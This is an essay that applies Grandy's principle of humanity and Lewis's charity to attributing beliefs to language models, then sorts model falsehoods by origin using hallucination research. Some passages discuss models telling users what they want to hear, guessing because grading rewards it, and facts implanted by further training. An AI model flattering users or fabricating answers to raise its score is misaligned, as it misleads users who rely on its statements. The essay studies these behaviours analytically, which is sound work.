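A model's evidence must include more than the prompt. If a user asks for the capital of France, nothing in the question supports the answer "Paris", so an interpreter who counted only the prompt would have to call the model's most reliable answers unreasonable. It makes more sense to count the training text too, since the model learned about France from it. The model usually can't cite the passages it learned from, but most people can't remember where they learned that Paris is the capital either.

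Hofweber and colleagues would object that training is something developers do to a model, not a process in which the model responds to reasons. That fairly describes adjusting weights to predict the next token. But a young child doesn't weigh evidence when she learns the names of things from her parents, and her beliefs about those names can still be reasonable. A better test of whether she responds to evidence is what she does later, when someone gives her a reason to think her parents were wrong. An interpreter can give a trained model the same test.

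If the training text counts as evidence, it is hard to know which falsehoods a model should believe after training on most of the good writing on the internet. Herrmann and Levinstein rejected reasonableness as a criterion for belief partly for this reason. They also thought that true beliefs explain a model's successes better than reasonable ones do. Their alternative, truth, is easier to apply, but it helps an interpreter little when a model has learned from misleading text. Developers control both the training text and the prompt, so they could give a model consistent but false evidence about almost anything, and it would then be reasonable for the model to hold false beliefs.

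## Interpreting by the principle of humanity

Richard Grandy set out the principle of humanity in his 1973 article on translation, "Reference, Meaning, and Belief". An interpreter who follows it can conclude that a speaker is wrong, or even reasons badly, as long as she can understand how someone would make that mistake. In interpreting Kurt, she cares less about how many of his beliefs are true, or how well they fit together, than about whether she would have believed the same things in his place.

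### Translating in order to predict

Grandy began with the purpose of translation. He thought people want to know what others mean mainly to predict and explain their behavior. If Kurt says "Es regnet", and the interpreter thinks he believes it is raining and dislikes getting wet, she can predict that he will take an umbrella.

To make that prediction, she needs to know Kurt's beliefs and desires and have a model of how they lead to action. One candidate is decision theory, which says that a rational person chooses the action with the highest expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Gibson reports that Grandy rejected this model because nobody predicts people that way in practice. The objection seems to be that the calculation would require all of a person's beliefs and desires, while we predict people using only a few.

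According to Grandy, we use ourselves as the model instead. The interpreter imagines having some of Kurt's beliefs and desires and works out what she would do. This works only if Kurt's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to the world in much the same way as hers.

Grandy says that a translation is useless for our purposes when it connects someone's beliefs and desires in a way "too bizarre for us to make sense of". Siantonas illustrates this with two translations of what a bridegroom says. On the first, he wants to dance with his bride but believes he will look clumsy. Anyone familiar with weddings can predict that he will dance anyway. On the second, he wants to dance with an abacus and believes that this will halve the number of shots Leeds United have on goal. We can't tell what he will do next, or even whether he wants the team to win.

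He therefore requires a translation to make the relations among the speaker's beliefs, the speaker's desires and the world "as similar to our own as possible". The beliefs can still be very different from ours. A fisherman who has never left his island may share few of the interpreter's opinions, but she can still predict his behaviour if he trusts his eyes, listens to his neighbours and avoids what he fears.

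This argument shows that a bizarre translation is useless to us, not that it is false. Siantonas thinks Grandy mainly wanted to explain how we find out what people mean, and left readers to decide how much this tells them about what meaning is. Colin McGinn is more explicit about a similar principle of his own, which assumes that speakers generally trust their experience. He says that a person who systematically distrusted their experience could exist, but we could not interpret them.

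Interpretationists can't easily separate what a being believes from how we work out what it believes, since they define having a belief by how well attributing it explains behaviour. If they make the principle of humanity part of what it is to have beliefs, a being whose mind worked very differently from ours would have none. Grandy's argument from prediction supports only the weaker conclusion that we would be bad at working out what such a being believed.

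### The man with the martini

Grandy's main example is set at a party. Paul looks at a man drinking a martini and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man isn't a philosopher. But there is another man with a martini out of sight in the garden who is a philosopher, and Paul doesn't know he is there.

Paul is clearly talking about the man in front of him and is mistaken about him. Maximizing agreement would wrongly lead an interpreter to take him to be talking about the man in the garden, because that makes his sentence true. In Paul's place, we might easily take a stranger for a philosopher, but we would have no opinion about someone we had never seen or heard of. Grandy, quoted by Gibson, thinks it better to attribute "an explicable falsehood than a mysterious truth".

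This verdict rests on a causal theory of belief, which says that a person can have beliefs about a physical object only if they have had some causal contact with it, however indirect. Light from the man in front of him has reached Paul's eyes, but Paul has had no such contact with the man in the garden. Contact can also come through other people's words, which is how Charles can have beliefs about Caesar.

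The principle of humanity could be summed up as minimizing inexplicable error, where an inexplicable error is a false belief for which the interpreter can give no account of how the speaker came to hold it. This makes it easy to compare with the agreement variant. But Grandy's own wording is about similarity to us, and the summary, taken literally, doesn't settle his own example:

| Whom Paul is talking about | Errors | Inexplicable errors | Inexplicable beliefs, true or false |
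|---|---|---|---|
| The man in front of him | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The man in the garden | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An interpreter who counts errors will favour the man in the garden. If she counts only inexplicable errors, the interpretations tie, because a belief about the man in the garden would be inexplicable but not false. She gets the right answer only if she counts all inexplicable beliefs, including true ones.

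The difference is usually small, since it is rarely hard to explain why someone is right. But it would matter if a language model gave the correct birth year for a chemist who did not appear in its training data. An interpreter who looked only for inexplicable errors could credit the model with a true belief. One who followed Grandy would ask how the model could have known, and might conclude that it had guessed.

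The principle of humanity also makes it easier to interpret ancient people who thought the Earth was flat. Davidson doubted that they were thinking about the Earth at all. Siantonas replies that an interpreter should consider what evidence they had. Before people compared the stars visible from widely separated places, they had no compelling reason to reject a flat Earth, and with only their evidence we might well have agreed with them. Aristotle evidently took earlier thinkers, including Anaximenes and Democritus, to believe in a flat Earth, since he argued against them.

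### Lewis's common method

A year after Grandy, Lewis proposed a related constraint called the "Principle of Charity". In its crude form, the interpreter attributes her own beliefs and desires to Karl, the person being interpreted, as far as the other constraints allow. Lewis thought it more charitable to allow for Karl's evidence and training. The interpreter should leave out any of her beliefs that he has had no reason to share, and attribute to him the errors she would have made, or should have made, with his evidence and training.

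Lewis's improved version requires a single inductive method, a way of getting from evidence to beliefs, that works for both of them. If M is the method, then:

M(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs

M(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs

An interpretation can satisfy Lewis's constraint even when the interpreter and the person interpreted disagree. Suppose that someone who has seen n swans, w of them white, has a credence of (w + 1) / (n + 2) that the next will be white. An interpreter who has seen 98 swans, all white, has a credence of 0.99. Karl, who has seen eight swans, all black, has a credence of 0.1. They disagree strongly, but they have reasoned in the same way, so the interpretation fits the constraint perfectly. Lewis treats desires similarly. A common set of basic values should lead from our beliefs to our desires and from Karl's beliefs to his.

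The match is only approximate because Karl's upbringing may have changed his method or his values. Lewis's examples are a taste for raw eel and a wariness of generalizing too quickly, either of which Karl might have acquired or missed. Common sense doesn't tell us exactly how training affects people, so Lewis recommends setting those effects aside and then not applying the constraint too strictly.

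Lewis describes his constraint in terms of what Karl ought to believe, whereas Grandy compares speakers with us as we actually are. Gibson follows the philosopher Ed Stein in reading the principle of humanity as allowing for ways of reasoning that people commonly use but shouldn't. Suppose a gambler sees red come up five times in a row on a roulette wheel and bets on black because he thinks it is due. His reasoning is bad because earlier spins don't affect the next one, but most people can feel its attraction. By Grandy's standard, an interpreter can readily attribute the mistake to him.

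*Rationality and Charity* (1983) defends this kind of freedom for the sciences. It argues that strong principles of charity are likely to prevent researchers from understanding human behaviour and helping people improve it, because psychologists and economists often have good reasons to interpret their subjects as irrational.

### A defence of Davidson

Fitzgerald (2008) argues in *Charity and Humanity in the Philosophy of Language* that Grandy's criticism is sound against Quine's principle of charity but not against Davidson's more refined version. The criticism may not apply to Quine either, since Gibson and Siantonas both question whether he wanted to maximize agreement. The martini case is clearest as an objection to Wilson's rule, which does count how many statements come out true.

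Whether Davidson's version handles this case depends on how we read it. He gave less weight to errors that are easy to understand, such as mistaking a stranger's profession. An interpreter who does only that will still wrongly take Paul to be talking about the man in the garden, because on that interpretation Paul makes no mistake at all, while on the correct one he makes a mistake about the man in front of him, even if it counts for little.

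Gibson suggests a better reading of Davidson's mature principle, on which an interpreter should attribute as few beliefs without adequate grounds as possible, whether they are true or false. Paul has no grounds for a belief about a man he doesn't know is there, so the interpreter correctly takes him to mean the man in front of him. This supports Fitzgerald's defence but brings Davidson very close to Grandy. They still differ over the gambler. On Gibson's reading, Davidson's interpreter judges beliefs by how evidence ought to support them, so the gambler's belief counts against her interpretation, even if that interpretation may still be the best available. Grandy's interpreter only needs to recognize the mistake as a human one.

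Davidson had reason not to go further, because his interpreter starts without knowing what anyone believes. She therefore can't rely on a psychological theory of how people reason, since researchers would have needed to attribute beliefs to people to develop it. Hans-Johann Glock similarly objects that we can't ask what we would believe in someone's position until we know that position, which includes his other beliefs and desires. Gibson answers that the interpreter can compare complete interpretations and choose the one whose overall pattern of relations is most like our own, without first knowing any of the speaker's beliefs.

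Gibson sees a harder problem in Grandy's reliance on imagination. The interpreter has to attribute beliefs to herself to find out what she would believe in Kurt's place. Grandy can allow this because he is explaining translation. But interpretationists want to explain what it is to have beliefs, and they can't do so by starting from an interpreter who already has some.

### A language model's place

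An interpreter who applies the principle to a model has to imagine being in its place. For a chatbot that handles only text, the closest human equivalent might be a scholar who has spent her whole life in a sealed library. She has read far more than anyone else, but she has never seen rain and usually can't remember where she read something. When someone pushes a question under the door, she has to answer in ink, which she can't erase. Her teachers gave her marks for good answers and none for leaving the page blank.

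The scholar's situation makes several kinds of mistake easy to understand. If the newest book in her library is a year old, she may think it is still last year. A model whose training text ended in 2025 may get the date wrong in 2026 unless something in its prompt gives the date. Like the scholar, who can't erase her mistakes, a model can't delete tokens it has already written, but it can correct itself later in the answer. Many models also write out their reasoning before answering, which gives them a chance to catch mistakes.

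Unlike the other two, the pressure to answer can explain what the scholar writes without explaining what she believes. A student in an oral exam who has forgotten a date may name a likely one because silence would get no marks, though she probably doesn't believe her answer.

Under the principle of humanity, an interpreter considers what she would believe in the model's position, and that position depends on the system. A model with a search tool can find texts newer than its training data, and one that accepts photographs has some limited access to the world beyond text. This access makes some errors harder to explain. If a model has just found a biographical dictionary that gives an obscure chemist's birth year as 1911, and it still writes 1902, its interpreter can no longer easily say that she would have made the same mistake.

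A language model's lack of perception raises a more basic difficulty. Siantonas describes how McGinn would interpret a brain in a vat that says there is a round red thing in front of it. McGinn would work out what experience the brain is having, assume that it trusts that experience, and conclude that it falsely believes there is something round and red in front of it. An interpreter can't use this method on a text-only model if the model has no experience of red to trust. Grandy's condition is easier to meet because it requires only indirect causal contact. People saw red things and wrote about them, and the model learned from what they wrote.

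The interpreter also needs to attribute desires to the model, since a belief alone doesn't predict any action. Suppose a user asks a model to book a table for two, and it tries another restaurant after finding the first one full. We would do the same if we wanted the user to have dinner out. Although the model doesn't eat, the relation between its apparent beliefs, its apparent desires and its actions is then much like ours.

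Human abilities can be a poor guide to a model's, so interpreters may predict a model badly by imagining themselves in its place, even though it learned from a great deal of writing about people acting on their beliefs. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* observes that a person's skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar ones, while models can do one task very well and fail at another much like it. Its example is an arithmetic problem in which Oliver picks kiwis on three days and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average, which makes no difference to how many there are. In 2025, researchers from Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse on variations like this than on the original problems.

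Those models are now old, and models that can solve research problems in physics are unlikely to be confused by a mention of small kiwis. But when a model's abilities are still uneven in this way, some of its mistakes will surprise an interpreter who imagines herself in its place.

An interpreter may also do better to compare a language model to a rational agent than to herself. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) considers whether researchers can predict models' choices in decision problems from their beliefs and desires. It starts from an interpretationist view, which assumes that the model is rational, not that it resembles a person. The paper finds that the probabilities models state in words are relatively good measures of their beliefs, especially for highly capable models, although earlier work had found that models' stated beliefs and actions were inconsistent.

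These problems are only a small part of what people use models for. But Grandy's practical objection to decision theory has less force here, because researchers can set up a choice that depends on only a few beliefs. If the strongest models behave more like ideal decision makers than like people, we no longer need to interpret them by analogy with ourselves in order to predict them.

### Two ways to explain an error

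The interpreter can explain some errors by recognizing how a person could have made them, for example by trusting a bad source or jumping to a conclusion. She can explain others only by how developers built and trained the system. The beliefs she attributes depend on which kind of explanation she requires.

Older models often gave the number of r's in "strawberry" as two. A literate person looking at the word would rarely make this mistake. The usual explanation is that the model receives tokens, not individual letters, so "strawberry" might reach the network as two or three numbered pieces.

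An interpreter who requires a human explanation for a false belief should hesitate to say that a model believes "strawberry" has two r's. She might conclude that the model has no view about the spelling and is guessing. If she accepts an explanation based on the model's design, she can attribute the false belief, because she knows how it could have arisen.

The choice can also affect whether a system has beliefs at all. Suppose a model makes a hundred errors, of which sixty are mistakes that people also make and forty can be explained only by the model's design or training. By the human standard, the forty count heavily against treating the model as a believer, and might be enough to rule it out. If technical explanations are acceptable, the forty don't count against it.

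Someone who prefers the human standard might still accept the spelling mistake, because a person who received only a code number for each part of a word might miscount its letters too. On this view, the way text reaches the model is part of its evidence, so we should take it into account when we imagine ourselves in the model's place.

A sensible way to imagine ourselves in the model's place is to imagine having its evidence and circumstances while keeping our own way of reasoning. If we also imagined having its weights and everything they do, we would make all of its mistakes, because we would be the model. Suppose a model changes its answer about the chemist's birth year whenever the interpreter adds a blank line to the question. The blank line gives it no new evidence, and no person would change her mind because of one. The error is inexplicable by the human standard, even if an engineer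 can trace exactly how it happened.

Lewis's constraint raises the same question, because training shapes a model's inductive method much more thoroughly than upbringing shapes Karl's. The interpreter can require the model to share our method, allowing for minor differences, or she can accept whatever method training gave it. In the second case, the constraint rules out very little, because some method will fit almost any beliefs she attributes to the model.

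The principle of humanity would be too weak in the same way if we accepted every technical explanation, because every output of a computer program has some causal explanation. If the machine that prints random sentences printed "Snow is hot", its maker could explain how it selected those words, so the machine would pass too. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, though he calls these generalized attitudes and leaves open whether they are beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense. If the thermostat's sensor is stuck, a repairman can fully explain why it misrepresents the temperature, but that explanation gives us no additional reason to say that the thermostat has a false belief.

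### When an explanation leaves room for belief

A technical explanation doesn't rule out a belief. A neurologist who traced every step from the rain outside Kurt's window to his words "Es regnet" would not have shown that he didn't believe it was raining. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) criticizes arguments that try to debunk the idea that language models have minds. To debunk the claim that a model has a particular belief, we would need more than a description of the computation that produced its answer. We would also need to know whether attributing the belief explains anything further.

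Grandy's principle covers both how the world gives rise to beliefs and how beliefs combine with desires to produce action. An interpreter who accepts technical explanations no longer requires a model's beliefs to arise as ours do, but she can still require them to affect its actions as ours would.

Suppose a model says that a chemist was born in 1902. If it believes this, it should put his age in 1950 at 47 or 48 and leave him off a list of chemists born after 1905. It should also reconsider when it finds a reliable source that gives another date. Attributing the belief predicts all of this, whereas knowing how often "1902" appeared near his name in the training text would not. But if nothing else the model does depends on the date, attributing the belief explains only that one output and adds nothing to the technical explanation.

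Under this compromise between the two standards, a model can acquire a belief in a way humans do not, but the belief must do at least some of the things beliefs do.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) offers another kind of explanation, which treats the system as rational. It adapts an idea from game theory, Berk-Nash rationalizability, to argue that hallucination and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) are rationalizable for an agent whose model of the world is wrong. Roughly, the agent does what seems best given the possibilities it considers, but the truth may not be among them. More experience can then lead it to the false account that fits best without ever correcting the mistake.

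This explanation attributes beliefs, but they may not be the ones the model's words express. A guest who tells his host that a dull dinner was delicious believes that the remark will please her, not that it is true. If a model calls a bad poem brilliant because it expects praise to be well received, its mistake may be about what is best to say, not about the poem. The explanation then shows why the model made the false statement, but gives us no reason to attribute to it a false belief about the poem.

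### When to stop looking for reasons

Some behaviour may have no reason behind it. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) start from the puzzle that impressive models can behave in apparently irrational ways. They point out that social scientists have long faced a similar puzzle with strange behaviour in other cultures, and have had to ask whether it is ever right to call it irrational. They argue that the pragmatic and pluralist approaches developed in the social sciences are also useful for understanding language models, and help to show when behaviour really is irrational and is better explained in non-rational terms.

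The difference is familiar from human customs. Suppose a visitor watches some farmers pour beer on a field before sowing it. The farmers might believe that beer makes grain grow, which would be a mistake about farming. They might be honouring their ancestors and have no such belief. Or they might have no reason and do it only because their parents did. To decide between these explanations, the visitor could look for evidence, such as whether the farmers use more beer on poor soil.

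An interpreter can treat a model's odd behaviour in the same way. Suppose a chatbot ends every message by offering more help, even after the user has said goodbye. It might believe that the user wants something else. But if it makes the same offer after the user has asked it to stop three times, that explanation becomes implausible. A better one may be that training rewarded answers that ended this way, and the habit now appears whether or not it serves a purpose.

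The spelling mistake allows a more direct comparison. If the model believes that "strawberry" has two r's, it should give that answer however the word is written. The technical explanation predicts that putting spaces between the letters will help, because the network will then usually receive each letter separately. If the model now counts three, the result supports the technical explanation, and the interpreter has little reason to attribute a belief about the spelling to the model.

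An interpreter who explains one piece of a model's behaviour non-rationally doesn't have to explain everything it does that way. People sneeze, make slips of the tongue and hold considered opinions about politics, and we explain these in different ways. The best explanation can also depend on what the interpreter needs it for. A user deciding whether to follow a chatbot's directions wants to know where it believes the station is. A developer who wants to stop its repeated offers of help needs to know which part of its training produced them.

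An interpreter can also stop looking for reasons too soon. A visitor who dismisses a custom as meaningless may not have asked enough questions. Similarly, a model's answer that looks like a malfunction may be right, as GPT-6 Astra's disputed answers to several physics problems turned out to be.

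## Sorting a model's falsehoods by how they arise

If a model gives the wrong birth year for a chemist, it may be repeating an error from a reference book, guessing, or following a date the user mentioned. The sentence would be the same in each case, so an interpreter needs other evidence to find out how the mistake arose.

Five kinds of confident falsehood cover most of the cases that matter for interpretation:

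| Kind of falsehood | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Misconception repeated from training text | The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | Look for the claim in the training text or among common human mistakes |
| Fabrication that changes | The chemist was born in 1902, or in 1904 the next time | Ask the same question many times and compare the answers |
| Fabrication that stays the same | The chemist studied in Leipzig, in every sample, though no text says so | Ask many times, then check that no source makes the claim |
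| Falsehood accepted from the user | A 1991 novel came out in 1987, as the user said | Ask again without the user's claim |
| False fact implanted by further training | Cakes should bake at 450°F | Compare the model with the version from before that training |

Only the fabrications are hallucinations in the narrow sense.

### Misconceptions repeated from training text

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced TruthfulQA, which measures how often models repeat popular misconceptions when asked questions that many people get wrong because of them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) cite it as evidence that models reproduce errors from their training text, which they call "garbage in, garbage out". A base model that predicts its training text well will also predict the errors in it. Post-training reduces some of these errors, including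 common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) points out that errors from wrong stored information usually come with low uncertainty, so detectors that look for uncertainty tend to miss them. An interpreter looking for these errors does better to search for the claim itself.

The search can also mislead her. A model that guesses may happen to produce a common mistake. An error that appears in only one obscure book is hard to find, especially if the developer hasn't published the training text, and if she misses it, she would probably classify a repeated error as a fabrication.

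### Why facts seen once lead to errors

Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would make false statements even if everything in its training text were true. Their argument compares writing statements with judging them. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of true statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and false ones chosen at random. Any base model can take this test if we count it as accepting a statement whenever it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Then

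err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_test is the share of the test it gets wrong, and |V| is the number of possible true statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total the source gives them.

The two kinds of mistake on the test explain the formula. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives it a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. Rejecting a true statement means the model has put it among the unlikely ones. A well-calibrated model gives the unlikely statements as much total probability as the source does, and most of that goes to false statements because most possible statements are false.

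Birthdays show how this leads to errors. Nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so if the training text never mentions it, the model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's to estimate how many birthdays are missing from the text. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species she has seen. The chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%.

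The corresponding figure for a model is the singleton rate, sr. It is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2 / m − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, here 364. If the singleton rate is 0.20, N is a billion and the model is perfectly calibrated, the error rate is at least

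0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 ≈ 0.19

With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, so the formula rules out no error rate. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible for large N.

A model may get a birthday right after seeing it once. The number of birthdays it has seen only once indicates how many it has never seen. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong but often invent one for an obscure chemist, because they are less likely to have seen the chemist's.

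Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives an earlier version of the result, without prompts or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this version treats anything the source of the training documents could produce as a fact, whether or not it is true. A model that repeats a misconception from its source therefore isn't hallucinating, which matches the narrow sense of the word. Oddly, though, a true statement that the source could never produce does count as a hallucination. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes simulations in which Miao and Kearns varied how much of the training data was new, and hallucination changed as the theory predicted.

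Errors are avoidable under this theory. A program that answered a fixed list of questions correctly and said "I don't know" to everything else would never be wrong, but it would be a badly calibrated predictor of text. Training base models to predict text pushes them towards good calibration, and so towards these errors. Post-training could teach models to say "I don't know", because they no longer have to predict text.

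### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues think developers often undo this benefit by optimizing models for tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. One says "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on those 40 and gets four right, so it scores 64 despite making 36 false statements. On such tests, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

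"Why Language Models Hallucinate" checked ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide suggested that "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing a fabrication.

Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in each question's instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If p is the chance that an answer is right, its expected score is

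p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.75, a mistake costs three points. A model with a 40% chance of being right about the chemist's birth year would then expect to lose 1.4 points by answering. A target of zero gives the usual grading, under which it would expect to gain 0.4.

This argument shows what a model should do to score well on these tests, and it explains how a model could learn to state a date to which it assigns a low probability. It also applies to models that can search the web, since guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds nothing. It doesn't show how strongly any developer's training depends on these tests, and a developer could penalize mistakes in training even if the public tests don't.

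### Fabrications that change and fabrications that stay the same

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Asking more than once reveals this kind of fabrication, because a model that had learned one wrong date would normally repeat it.

Semantic entropy turns this test into a number. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect hallucinations in a 2024 article in *Nature*. As Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, it groups a model's answers by meaning, so that "He was born in 1902" and "1902" count as the same answer. If p(c) is the total probability of the answers with meaning c, the semantic entropy is

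H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Suppose the model gives the chemist's birth year as 1902 with a probability of 0.4, 1904 with 0.35, and each of five other years with 0.05. Then H is about 1.48. If it gave his place of study as Leipzig with a probability of 0.97 and Berlin with 0.03, H would be only 0.13.

A low score doesn't mean that the answer is true or that the model learned it from a text. The model would also score 0.13 if it named Paris as the capital of France with probability 0.97 and Lyon with probability 0.03. Semantic entropy can therefore detect a fabrication that changes from sample to sample, but it can't distinguish a consistent fabrication from a repeated misconception or a correct answer.

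Researchers can rule out repetition by asking about things they have made up, since no text could have supplied the answer. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tests four small models on invented subjects and counts any specific answer as a fabrication. *PhantomBench* (2026) does the same with nonexistent concepts and reports that models respond to them much as they do to rare real ones, so the method can also tell us something about real but obscure subjects, such as little-known chemists.

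The *Relational Linearity* experiment always took the most likely token, so it couldn't show whether the answers would have changed from sample to sample. An interpreter could find out by sampling repeatedly. If she invented a chemist with a Hungarian name, a model might give Budapest as his birthplace every time, because the name makes that the best guess. The answer would still be a fabrication, even though it is consistent and rests on something the model has learned about Hungarian names.

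*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "delusion" for false answers that models give with unusually high confidence, and says that these answers persist despite evidence against them. The term covers both learned mistakes and fabrications, so an interpreter still has to look for the source of each false answer.

### Certain mistakes about facts a model can recall

A model can be nearly certain of a wrong answer even when it can give the right one. Simhi and colleagues looked for cases where a model answered a plain question correctly every time, answered it wrongly when extra text came before it, and was more certain of the wrong answer than a set threshold. They chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

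The extra text was fairly harmless. In one version, a child asked for help with a school project. In the other, Alice asked Bob the questions, and Bob was a student who only needed to pass a test. Simhi and colleagues took questions from two general-knowledge datasets and tested seven models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the difference between that probability and the next most likely token's, and by semantic entropy.

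Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold. Post-training made the problem worse. With the child's request, about 20% of the base Mistral 7B model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5. After post-training, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

These errors recurred across the two settings more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues found that 27% of the high-certainty errors Llama made on one collection in either setting appeared in both. For randomly chosen groups of errors of the same size, the overlap was under 4%.

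None of this is direct evidence about fabrications that fill a gap in what a model has learned, because the first check excluded those cases. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) includes them, sorting errors by whether the model can produce the right answer and how certain it is of the wrong one. It tests this sorting by altering activations to push the models towards correct answers. This corrected up to 22% of the errors on questions the models could answer, but less than 8% of the others. The category for errors made with certainty and without the right information still includes both memorized mistakes and confident fabrications.

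For a more recent test, described in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked small Llama and Gemma models each question in up to 30 other wordings, with different instructions and sampling settings. If any attempt produced the right answer, they called the original mistake a semantic illusion. If every attempt was wrong and none expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. If no attempt was right but at least one expressed doubt, they put the question in a third group.

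| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Also allowed to say "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Most of the confabulations disappeared when the instructions allowed the model to say it didn't know. This fits the view that models guess partly because they have learned that they are supposed to answer, although DeepSeek-V3 still invented birthdays when given the same permission. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed, on average, half of the few confabulations that remained.

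The labels stabilize after about ten rewordings, but a single right answer is weak evidence that a model has the information. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly and Llama only 13%. A model guessing with a 10% chance of success each time would get at least one of 30 independent attempts right about 96% of the time, and Kim and colleagues' test would count the lucky guess as recall. An interpreter could reduce this problem by requiring the right answer to be the most common one.

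The test also labels a misconception a confabulation if the model repeats it in every wording, even though the model didn't make it up. Kim and colleagues suggest that confabulations come from missing or inaccessible information, but a model can also have learned wrong information.

### Signals that a name is unfamiliar

Researchers can also look inside a network for signs that it lacks an answer. Some have traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, answers questions about people. They identified features, patterns of activation that go with particular concepts, and worked out which ones contributed to each answer. They then strengthened or weakened those features to see whether the answer changed.

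The model did not recognize the name Michael Batkin, and when asked which sport he plays, it said that it couldn't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. These features are active by default whenever someone asks the assistant a question. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model said "basketball". Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin case made the model name an apparently random sport instead.

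The same mechanism explains one of the model's ordinary mistakes. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the features for known answers, even though the model couldn't correctly name one of his papers. When the researchers weakened those features enough, the model declined to answer.

These studies examined only a few questions in detail, so they don't show how often fabrications arise this way. The researchers also had to change the features by large amounts to get clear effects, and strengthening the unknown-name features did not stop the model from answering about Jordan. But the Karpathy case shows how an interpreter could mistake a signal that a name is familiar for a sign that the model has the answer.

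*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) similarly concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it says is true. The study trained models to decline questions on which they had made one kind of fabrication. The models declined only 28% of the time on questions that led to another kind, where the internal states were specific to the subject of the question.

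Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how strongly ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights leaned towards answering a question before they wrote anything. They took the score of the most likely token that begins an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely token that begins an admission of ignorance. A positive result means the model leans towards answering. Their 3,000 questions included some with no known answer and others that left out information needed to answer them.

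When an answerable and an unanswerable question were picked at random, the answerable one scored higher about 81% of the time. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. The parts of the network that pushed the model towards answering tended to act early, while those that pushed it towards declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the lean.

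Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such errors are failures of control rather than knowledge. Their overall figure doesn't establish this for every error, because a signal can separate the two groups on average and still be absent from many of the questions that models get wrong. Their better evidence comes from a small program that used the activations of these parts of the network and was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models at deciding when to answer.

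Models also differ in what they do when they lack information about someone. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that some of the models it tested often declined to describe a person, while others always wrote a confident-looking biography. So an interpreter can't assume that a signal found in one model will have the same effect in another.

### Falsehoods accepted from the user

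If a model repeats a user's mistake but answers correctly when asked neutrally, the user's claim may have caused the error. But something else in the prompt may be responsible, since the child's request for help also led models to make mistakes, even though it contained no wrong answer. An interpreter can test this by changing the claim. If the model dates the 1991 novel to 1987 when the user does, to 1989 when the user says 1989, and to 1991 when the user gives no date, it is following the user. If it says 1987 whichever wrong date the user gives, the error has some other cause.

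A model may also repeat a false claim only because it has overlooked the error. Kim and colleagues took the term "semantic illusion" from research on people, who often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. An interpreter can ask a model directly whether the novel came out in 1987. A model that merely overlooked the wrong date should now correct it, while one that was trying to please the user may agree again.

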